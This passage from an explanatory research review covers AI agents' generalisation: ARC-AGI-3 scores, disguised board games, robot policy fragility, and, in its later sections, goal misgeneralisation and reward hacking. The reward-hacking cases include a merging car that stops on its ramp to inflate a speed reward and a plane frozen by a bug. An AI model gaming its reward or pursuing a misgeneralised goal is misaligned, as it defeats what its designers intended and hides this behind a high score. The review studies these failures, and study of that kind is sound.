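min[1, (human actions / AI actions)²]

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human reference player gets 25 percent for that level. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent.

The table shows how quickly that changed. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. A provider adapter instead preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

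| Model, and when the score appeared | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used its own compact notation to write down the rules it discovered, and used those rules to plan.

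Memory makes a large difference. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent in the standard setup and 98.0 percent with the adapter, using the same weights. This fits the earlier results from AdA and LocoFormer, where agents adapted well only if they could make good use of their recent experience.

These scores are strong evidence that pretrained models can adapt to unfamiliar rules, which Kansky's agents could not do. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the models have also had extensive later training, and developers have known the benchmark's format since its launch. When Claude Opus 5 made its large gain in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared it with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the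 hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern is consistent with the model having been trained on similar puzzles. Later models have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 and may also have improved on games that combine rules in less familiar ways.

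ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The games don't require quick reflexes, and no player is measured on a game before and after a small change to it.

### Familiar games with a new look or new rules

Pretraining gives a model assumptions about games described in its training data. These act like the prior of an agent that adapts in context, and they can help or mislead. In a quiz from *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81 percent of 72 multiple-choice questions about the rules of Crafter, a simple survival game. A model with that much knowledge could do well in the ordinary game without learning anything from play, so researchers have to change the game to test whether the model can also learn.

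*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) changes how tic-tac-toe is presented without changing the underlying game. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit on a three-by-three grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to each number, making the winning total 30. The table gives the share of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

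| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Four of the six models played the disguised game at least as well as the original, unlike the PPO agents, whose performance collapsed when *Breakout*'s colours changed. The models wrote more reasoning per move when the disguise was harder, which may be why some improved. GPT-OSS made more than twice as many mistakes when the game was disguised, but most people would probably also find the number game harder than the grid, so the extra mistakes aren't clear evidence that the model is brittle.

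Disguising a game doesn't rule out memorised strategies, because a model can recognise the game and recall how to play it. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the harder version and still played almost perfectly. This kind of sturdiness also doesn't guarantee strong play. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four against a moderately strong search program, and each model lost all ten of its games.

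Changing the rules tests more directly whether old knowledge gets in the way. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives vision-language models images of finished board games, such as Connect Four and Reversi, and compares their answers under standard and inverted rules. The image is the same both times, so a model that sees the board correctly can still answer wrongly by applying the standard rule, which the paper calls semantic fixation. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests the same risk during play, with hidden rules that deliberately contradict common knowledge about games. The agent has five or ten episodes to discover them, and the visible situation changes between episodes while the core rule stays the same.

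Unfamiliar positions can cause errors even under standard rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), a language model that reasoned before answering proposed illegal moves in more than 10 percent of unfamiliar chess positions, although it used about five times as much reasoning as in familiar ones. A strong move may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the pieces still move the same way, so a player who has learned the rules should slow down rather than break them. The paper has no human results for the same positions, but it cites evidence that an unfamiliar notation slowed human players without making them less accurate.

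## Why do robot policies built on pretrained models still fail under small changes?

These policies fail mainly because the last stage of their training uses narrow demonstrations. A policy can often reproduce them by memorising motions, without using what the model learned about objects and language in pretraining. The best recent policies lose much less performance under small changes than most of those tested in 2025, but moving the camera or starting the arm in an unusual pose still causes many failures. Nearly all of these policies learned by imitation, so their results are stronger evidence about pretraining than about reinforcement learning.

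### How a language model comes to move an arm

Like SIMA 2, a vision-language-action model for robots starts as a network trained on images and text. OpenVLA, an open model that many studies use, joins two pretrained image encoders to Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. At each step it receives one camera image and an instruction, and it outputs a small movement of the gripper. OpenVLA's developers, like Gato's, sorted the numbers in each movement command into bins, but they represented the bins with the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the model produces movements the way it would produce words (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*).

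Most such models are pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned on demonstrations of particular tasks, according to *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026). OpenVLA learns to predict the demonstrated action, as Gato did, in both its general robot training on Open X-Embodiment and its later fine-tuning, so neither stage uses reward. The newer π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, add a separate network that outputs a sequence of continuous movements, but they also learn from demonstrations.

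A known weakness of imitation learning is that errors can accumulate. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps in an 80-step task. If it always recovers at once, it averages 0.08 bad steps per attempt. If each mistake instead moves the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, and every later step is bad too, the average is about 3.2. In that case, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of bad steps.

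### Why 97 percent on LIBERO means little

LIBERO is the standard benchmark for these policies. Its simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, are grouped into four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many policies succeed more than 95 percent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training demonstrations. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

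Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Success rates fell from above 90 percent to zero or close to it when they moved the objects or made small changes to the task itself. The exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38 percent of the time on the Goal suite with the objects moved, while the other two models never did. Recolouring objects and rewording instructions reduced success rates less.

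The policies' behaviour suggests that they repeat learned movements even when the scene or instruction changes. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they left nothing there, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". This last result is weaker evidence of a fault than the grasp at a missing bottle, since the usual task is a sensible guess when nobody has given a readable instruction.

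### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured these weaknesses more systematically by testing ten models while changing one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality or the layout of objects. Some models' success rates fell from about 95 percent to below 30. Moving the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2 to 15.8 percent, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 6.6 percent. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, held up better, but its success rate fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 when the camera moved and to 37.2 when the starting pose changed.

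Some of these changes are large. The camera could be twice as far away or well round to the side, which might hide part of the scene. Lighting changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 11 points and background changes by only 5, so the policy doesn't need images that exactly match its training images. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because its close-up view changes little when the main camera is moved. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 16.8 percent after camera changes.

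Rewording the instruction also did relatively little harm, because the policy made little use of the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always named the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup. In training, the scene alone had been enough to identify the task, much as the camera angle was in the robot experiment by Xing and colleagues.

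Changes also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. If camera changes and image noise acted independently on OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate under both would be

59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1 ≈ 47 percent

Fei and colleagues tested every pair of six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials per pair, and consistently found that policies succeeded less often than they would if the two changes affected them independently. Testing one change at a time therefore makes a policy look more robust than it would be in a kitchen where the light, the camera and the furniture all differ.

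### What fine-tuning leaves undecided

Web images and text can teach a network what a bottle is, but they contain no motor commands, so only robot data can connect that concept to an arm movement. If the bottle stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the bottle" and "reach for this spot" fit the data equally well, just as following the ball and following the opponent's paddle can in *Pong*. The policy may therefore learn to reach for the spot even if the network can still recognise a bottle. General robot training could favour reaching for the bottle, but the Open X-Embodiment dataset also contains shortcuts.

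The same reasoning explains why changes to the camera or starting pose are so disruptive. If the camera is fixed during training, a position in the image always corresponds to the same position on the table, so the policy never has to work out where the camera is. If every demonstration starts from the same pose, the policy never learns how to return to the usual path from elsewhere. A person steering the arm through a moved camera would also make mistakes at first, but would soon correct for them. OpenVLA can't adapt this way because it processes one image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones.

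A policy that fails under small changes may still retain much of its knowledge from pretraining. The method in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) adapts a policy to a new visual setting using one human demonstration per task. If one demonstration is enough, the policy could probably already recognise objects and needed a correction for the new view.

### Equal scores, unequal robustness

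*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven policies under 22 perturbations to the images, the instructions, the robot's readings of its own position, the execution of its movements and the surroundings. The study tested each perturbation at three levels of severity and made 93,800 attempts in all. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent under normal conditions to 40–63 percent under perturbation.

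GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95 percent on the unchanged LIBERO tasks, but under perturbation they scored 57.4 and 49.7 percent. CogACT scored slightly lower on the unchanged tasks, at 94 percent, but scored 58.3 percent under perturbation. The ordinary LIBERO score did not show which of the three policies was most robust.

These averages combine perturbations that may remove information the robot needs with ones that don't. Covering part of the image, which may hide something the robot needs, did the most damage and left policies with about a third of their normal success rate. Adding irrelevant text to the instruction is a fairer test of fragility. With the mildest form of added text, five policies kept at least 60 percent of their normal success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2 percent.

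The instruction probably does influence OpenVLA-OFT's movements, because its performance collapsed when words were added, which could not happen if it ignored language. But that influence probably depends more on the format of the text than on its meaning.

### What has improved, and why

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, a policy they had built on the pretrained model Qwen3.5-4B and trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. It succeeded on 96.75 percent of those tasks and, without further training, on 80.03 percent of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 variants. The original OpenVLA had succeeded on 15.6 percent of the variants and OpenVLA-OFT on 69.6 percent. ABot-M0 attempted each variant only once, which is enough for a reliable average but not for judging any single variant.

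The table breaks down the LIBERO-Plus results by kind of change. This version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on all four suites together. The π0.5 results come from *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and are averaged here over the four suites. "Varied data" means additional training on demonstrations that include these kinds of change.

| Success rate (%) after a change in | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | π0.5, varied data |
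|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 93.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 78.6 | 70.2 |
| Instruction wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 79.8 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 96.2 |

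Training on varied data nearly solved the camera problem for both models that received it. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its overall score from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. The policies handled a kind of change they had practised, as a *Pong* agent can after training against lazy opponents. Varied data helped much less with starting poses. OpenVLA-OFT gained under nine points, and π0.5 got worse, although Feng and colleagues state that its training covered every kind of change in the test. A new starting pose requires different movements, which may be harder to learn from demonstrations than the same movements seen from a new camera angle.

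ABot-M0 had no such practice, so something else must explain its score, possibly its training objective. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a policy's architecture and demonstrations fixed and changed only what it learned to predict. When it learned to predict actions alone, it scored 95.25 percent on LIBERO and 45.55 percent on a fixed sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks. When it also learned to predict an encoded version of upcoming camera images, it scored 98.15 and 64.54 percent. That is a gain of about 3 points on the ordinary test and about 19 on the altered one. Predicting future images requires some grasp of how objects move, which memorised motions don't provide. Yu and colleagues chose the best of several prediction targets using these same scores, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. The improved policy still failed on about three quarters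 of the camera changes.

The base model seems to matter too. With action training alone, a policy built on Qwen3.5-2B scored 77.03 percent on the same LIBERO-Plus sample, compared with 45.55 percent for one built on a five-billion-parameter video generator. These policies also differ in other ways, including how the base model connects to the part that produces actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. A cleaner experiment kept the design the same and replaced the video generator's pretrained weights with random ones. Success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 97.65 to 84.40 percent with one prediction target and from 97.45 to 71.15 percent with another. Yu and colleagues give no LIBERO-Plus scores for this experiment, so it doesn't directly show whether pretraining protects against small changes.

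Larger pretrained models don't necessarily produce better robot policies. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 with four sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested it on RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots. Average success rose from 80.6 percent with 0.8 billion parameters to 85.5 percent with four billion, then fell to 83.8 percent with nine billion. They trained each version only once, so the fall may be due to chance, but the largest model showed no advantage over the four-billion-parameter one.

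### Trial and error instead of imitation

Reinforcement learning gives a policy experience of its own mistakes, which expert demonstrations lack. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps by fine-tuning OpenVLA in two ways on the same simulated task, putting an object on a plate. One policy imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, after which adding more demonstrations didn't help. The other was first trained on 140 demonstrations, then with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, using a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training varied the table, the object and their positions, but the arm always started in the same pose.

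| Test condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% and 90% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% and 71% |
| New instruction phrasing | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% and 95% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% and 76% |
| New starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% and 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% and 79% |

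The last column matters most for fragility, because the reinforcement learning policy was already better under normal conditions. It kept about the same share of its success as the imitation policy on new tables, and a far larger share when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. It had not been trained on new starting poses, but trial and error had taken the arm through many more positions than the motion planner's efficient paths did. It had also learned to recover from a failed grasp, while the imitation policy sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

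Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) found the same pattern in a replication, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a stronger imitation policy by using only 2,000 demonstrations and stopping training early. When positions and poses were altered, the imitation policy succeeded 46 percent of the time and the reinforcement learning policy 82 percent. Under visual changes, the rates were 74 and 76 percent.

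Their results also suggest that behaviour learned through heavy imitation is hard to undo. When reinforcement learning started from the finished imitation policy, success on altered positions and poses reached only 51 percent after a million steps, compared with 67 percent when it started from the lightly trained model. A third run, which also started from the lightly trained model but added a gradually removed penalty for straying from the imitation policy, reached 79 percent in the same number of steps.

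Reinforcement learning doesn't always help. RIPT-VLA, which adds it after imitation learning, scored 68.4 percent on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6. This is probably because the policy already succeeds 97 percent of the time on ordinary LIBERO tasks, so practising on them produces few failures to learn from, and none caused by a moved camera. Liu and colleagues' policy, by contrast, practised with varied objects and positions. Reinforcement learning can also damage the pretrained model. In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), updating the whole network during reinforcement learning sometimes made performance worse, while freezing the vision-language part prevented a collapse.

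### Evidence from real robots

Both comparisons took place in simulation, and there is less evidence from real robots. Feng and colleagues filmed a real arm running SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. By their account, it replayed a memorised sequence and missed when they moved the target. Their modified version, which samples a few important points in the image instead of processing all of it, followed the object to its new position. Its success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 28.6 points higher. In simulation, the same technique made π0.5 more robust to camera changes but less robust to new starting poses. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), earlier robustness studies usually found, as LIBERO-Plus did, that changes to camera angles and starting positions were harder for policies to handle than changes to lighting and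 backgrounds.

Reinforcement learning seems to help most with changes in starting position, but it is hard to do on physical robots. *FORCE* (2026) identifies the amount of practice it needs as the main obstacle. Poyarkov and colleagues' standard run took two million steps, which would take a single arm about 111 hours at five movements a second, and someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt.

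## Do broadly trained agents pursue the wrong goal in new situations?

Agents can pursue the wrong goal in new situations even after varied training with a correct reward. Variety prevents this only if some training tasks reward the intended goal but not the other goals the agent could have learned instead. The clearest examples come from agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. A pretrained agent can also be given its goal in words, which should help, but the evidence for this is still indirect.

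### Competent, but heading for the wrong place

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that exploits a loophole earns a high score, as the boat in the lagoon did, but an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the same reward it trained on, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). That reward was correct throughout training, but the agent could earn it by pursuing either the intended goal or the one it learned.

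To tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes. Either it is pursuing some reward R, or it is following a mechanical rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is how plausible each reward or rule seems in advance. A goal has misgeneralised if the test reward is low and, on average, the agent's behaviour is better explained by pursuing a reward than by following a rule. In a small gridworld, this method put the probability of goal pursuit at 99.99 percent for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and at 7 percent for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in complex games, so researchers usually have to infer the goal from what the agent does.

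Greater skill can make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate estimate of reward. A better world model makes the agent more competent in new situations, but if its reward estimate is biased, better planning makes it reach the wrong goal more reliably.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

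*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but it probably picked up most of these coins in passing, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2 percent of levels made the agents pursue the coin far more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. This remedy takes little effort if the designer knows what to vary.

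The designer also has to vary the goal's location enough during training. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around that corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only roughly. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

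Designers can't simply infer an agent's goal from its estimate of future reward. In CoinRun, that estimate was highest next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests that it was trying to move right rather than reach the wall.

Which goal an agent learns depends partly on which features its network picks up most easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then had each agent choose between two objects at a time, which training had never required. The agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. A single score for each object predicted which of the two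 an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores.

These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. The opposite happened in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. This might matter for pretrained agents, which go through several stages, but Brown and Young's networks were small and trained from scratch.

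### Following a partner who is wrong

A DeepMind agent shows that much more varied worlds don't solve the problem either. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how the agent learned by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It got +1 for each correct sphere and −1 for each wrong one, and it could see these rewards. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. But an expert partner that knew the order was present part of the time, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

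Training varied the size of the world, the bumpiness of the ground, the obstacles, and the partner's speed and absences. The resulting agent was quite robust. It could follow a human player and still learn the route with up to about 30 percent noise in the partner's movements, although it had never trained with a noisy partner.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skills and got stuck, but this reduced its score much less than competently following the anti-expert. The original DeepMind team also found that the agent would repeat a wrong route after its partner had left.

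Variety didn't help because every partner in training was nearly perfect. The agent had learned to adapt from its experience, but its training gave it no reason to treat a penalty as evidence against the partner. A penalty in training would more likely have meant that the agent had followed the partner carelessly. An extra training task, predicting the partner's position, may have strengthened the agent's habit of watching the partner.

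The way DeepMind introduced variety may even have kept the agent dependent. The team measured how much the agent gained from the expert as

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, not at all, or for the first half. The result is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that only follows the expert, and about 1 for one that also remembers the route.

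In a single small, flat world with four spheres, this measure rose towards 1 and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment. In the main training run, a program adjusted the variety of the tasks to keep the measure between 0.75 and 0.85. This kept the tasks at a difficulty where following a partner helped, so the agent never became independent. An independent agent would need a partner less, though it might still follow a misleading one.

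This dependence also makes it harder to tell whether the failure is goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues use that term only if the agent has, or could quickly acquire, the skills the intended goal requires. The trained agent couldn't solve the task alone, so the failure may partly be due to poor exploration skills. But the agent could have avoided most of the penalties by standing still.

Both papers suggest training with less reliable partners. A simpler experiment by Shah and colleagues supports this kind of remedy. Their agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples.

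### Looking for the mazes that expose the mistake

The minimax-regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is meant to find such situations without the designer having to know the wrong goal. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ, its shortfall from the best possible return, is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of mazes. The alternative is to find the policy that minimises the largest average regret an adversary can cause by choosing the mixture Λ:

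min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

If the agent can see the whole maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The paper's central guarantee is that a policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including the one it meets after training. A mouse that always runs to the corner can't come close to zero, because the adversary will put the cheese elsewhere. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the bound rises by the regret that no policy could avoid.

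The experiments used three gridworld games and varied the share of training mazes in which the intended and wrong goals required different actions. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed a share of about 10 percent to learn the intended goal in the cheese-in-the-corner game and in a version of keys and chests, and about 1 percent in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to reach the dish.

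The regret-based methods keep a store of high-regret mazes to practise on. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1 percent of the mazes exposed the mistake. ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to stored mazes, was the strongest method when it used exact regret values. With those values, it worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 exposed the mistake.

Computing exact regret requires a program that can solve every maze, which designers rarely have for harder tasks. A more realistic estimate takes the best return the agent has ever achieved in a maze and subtracts its current average. In the keys and chests task, agents seldom did well by luck in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate understated their regret there, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used this estimate.

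When the original mixture contained no mazes that exposed the mistake, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. For the sphere-visiting agent, the adversary would have to control the partner's honesty as well as the terrain, so someone would first have to think of making honesty adjustable.

### Does it help to state the goal?

A pretrained agent can still attack the wrong target. VPT, a *Minecraft* agent, first learned from 70,000 hours of human play and was then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping down a tree. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, and VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30 percent of episodes. The scene was contrived, with invisible blocks holding the villager still. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation,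 but VPT may still have been seeking wood and mistaken the villager for a tree trunk.

VPT doesn't take instructions. An agent that does could be told to collect the coin, and a pretrained model can already recognize a coin, so the instruction might clarify the goal where the reward is ambiguous. But if the coin is at the far right of every training level, an agent that ignores the instruction and runs right gets the same reward, and robot policies have learned to ignore instructions in this way. Training has to make the reward depend on following the instruction, for example by sending the agent to different objects in the same level.

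*STEVE-1* (2023) introduced an instruction-following agent built on VPT. When its instruction is a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. Its developers noticed fewer such errors with more training data, but in their example the weaker version punched the air when asked to punch a tree, which could reflect a lack of skill rather than pursuit of the wrong goal.

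Examples in a prompt can also override a written instruction. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns. The prompt told it to give the answer once it had all the values. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often output "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher is an old model without the instruction training that current models receive, so this result doesn't show that the problem is still common.

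Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train a newer pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question carried an irrelevant label that looked like a web index entry. When they put this label on simple mathematics problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. Accuracy barely changed, so a test of final answers would have missed the change in tool use.

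The habit formed only for web search, which the model had learned to use well. Labels suggesting code produced no comparable habit with Python, and the model's mathematics hardly improved in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that competence may make agents more prone to such shortcuts, though they compared only two tools and trained once per condition. Counterexamples helped here too. With another label, the habit weakened when 20 percent of the labelled training questions did not call for search, and it disappeared at 30 percent. The model was still trying to answer correctly but had learned a wrong cue for choosing a tool, which is a milder fault than a wrong final goal.

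There is better evidence that words can influence which of two goals a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), developers ask a language model for an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then drop that request when they use the model. This probably works because the request already produces the behaviour, so training does less to build it into the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in controlled tests this method let models learn one of two correlated traits while suppressing the other. But prompts that resemble the original request can bring the unwanted behaviour back, even when their literal meaning is harmless or the opposite of that request.

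## Do larger, broader and pretrained agents still exploit loopholes?

Larger and pretrained agents still exploited loopholes in experiments that measured both the observed and the hidden reward. Increasing model size lowered the rate of exploitation in some of these experiments and raised it in others. The rate depended at least as much on whether the exploit received less reward than the intended behaviour, and on how developers had trained the model beforehand. None of the experiments varied the number of training tasks, so the evidence on breadth is indirect.

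### Hiders that ran away and a car that never merged

Baker and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with three to six players, three to nine movable boxes and a few ramps. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run from the seekers endlessly (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). Adding a penalty could remove this loophole, which varying the number of players and boxes could not do.

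Pan and colleagues then studied how exploitation changes with network size. They wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Each agent trained on a flawed reward while the researchers recorded a second reward hidden from it. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

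In one traffic environment, a car must merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The agent controls that car's acceleration and sees its position and speed, and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The designer wants a short average journey time but rewards the agent for the average speed of all the cars.

Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But suppose 19 cars are travelling along the highway at 25 metres per second, and a merging car would slow all 20 to 22. If the car merges, the average speed is 22. If it stops on the ramp, the average is

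(19 × 25 + 0) / 20 = 23.75

even though its passengers never arrive. In the experiment, smaller networks merged and larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. The switch was abrupt. Once the networks passed a certain size, the observed reward rose quickly and the hidden reward dropped, so tests of the smaller networks would have given little warning.

The hidden reward fell in this way under five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of the five the fall was sudden. Longer training and finer control over the car's acceleration also lowered the hidden reward in the environments where Pan and colleagues tried them.

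One exception was a version of *Riverraid* in which the agent earned reward for keeping its plane alive and shooting as little as possible, while the hidden reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points in the game. As in XLand's "Stop rolling" task, the same skill increased both rewards. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

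### Size comparisons with pretrained models

Pan's agents started from random weights, and each learned a single task. Researchers repeated the comparison with pretrained models in 2026 and got conflicting results.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. They then used a much larger model to judge whether each response did what the designers wanted.

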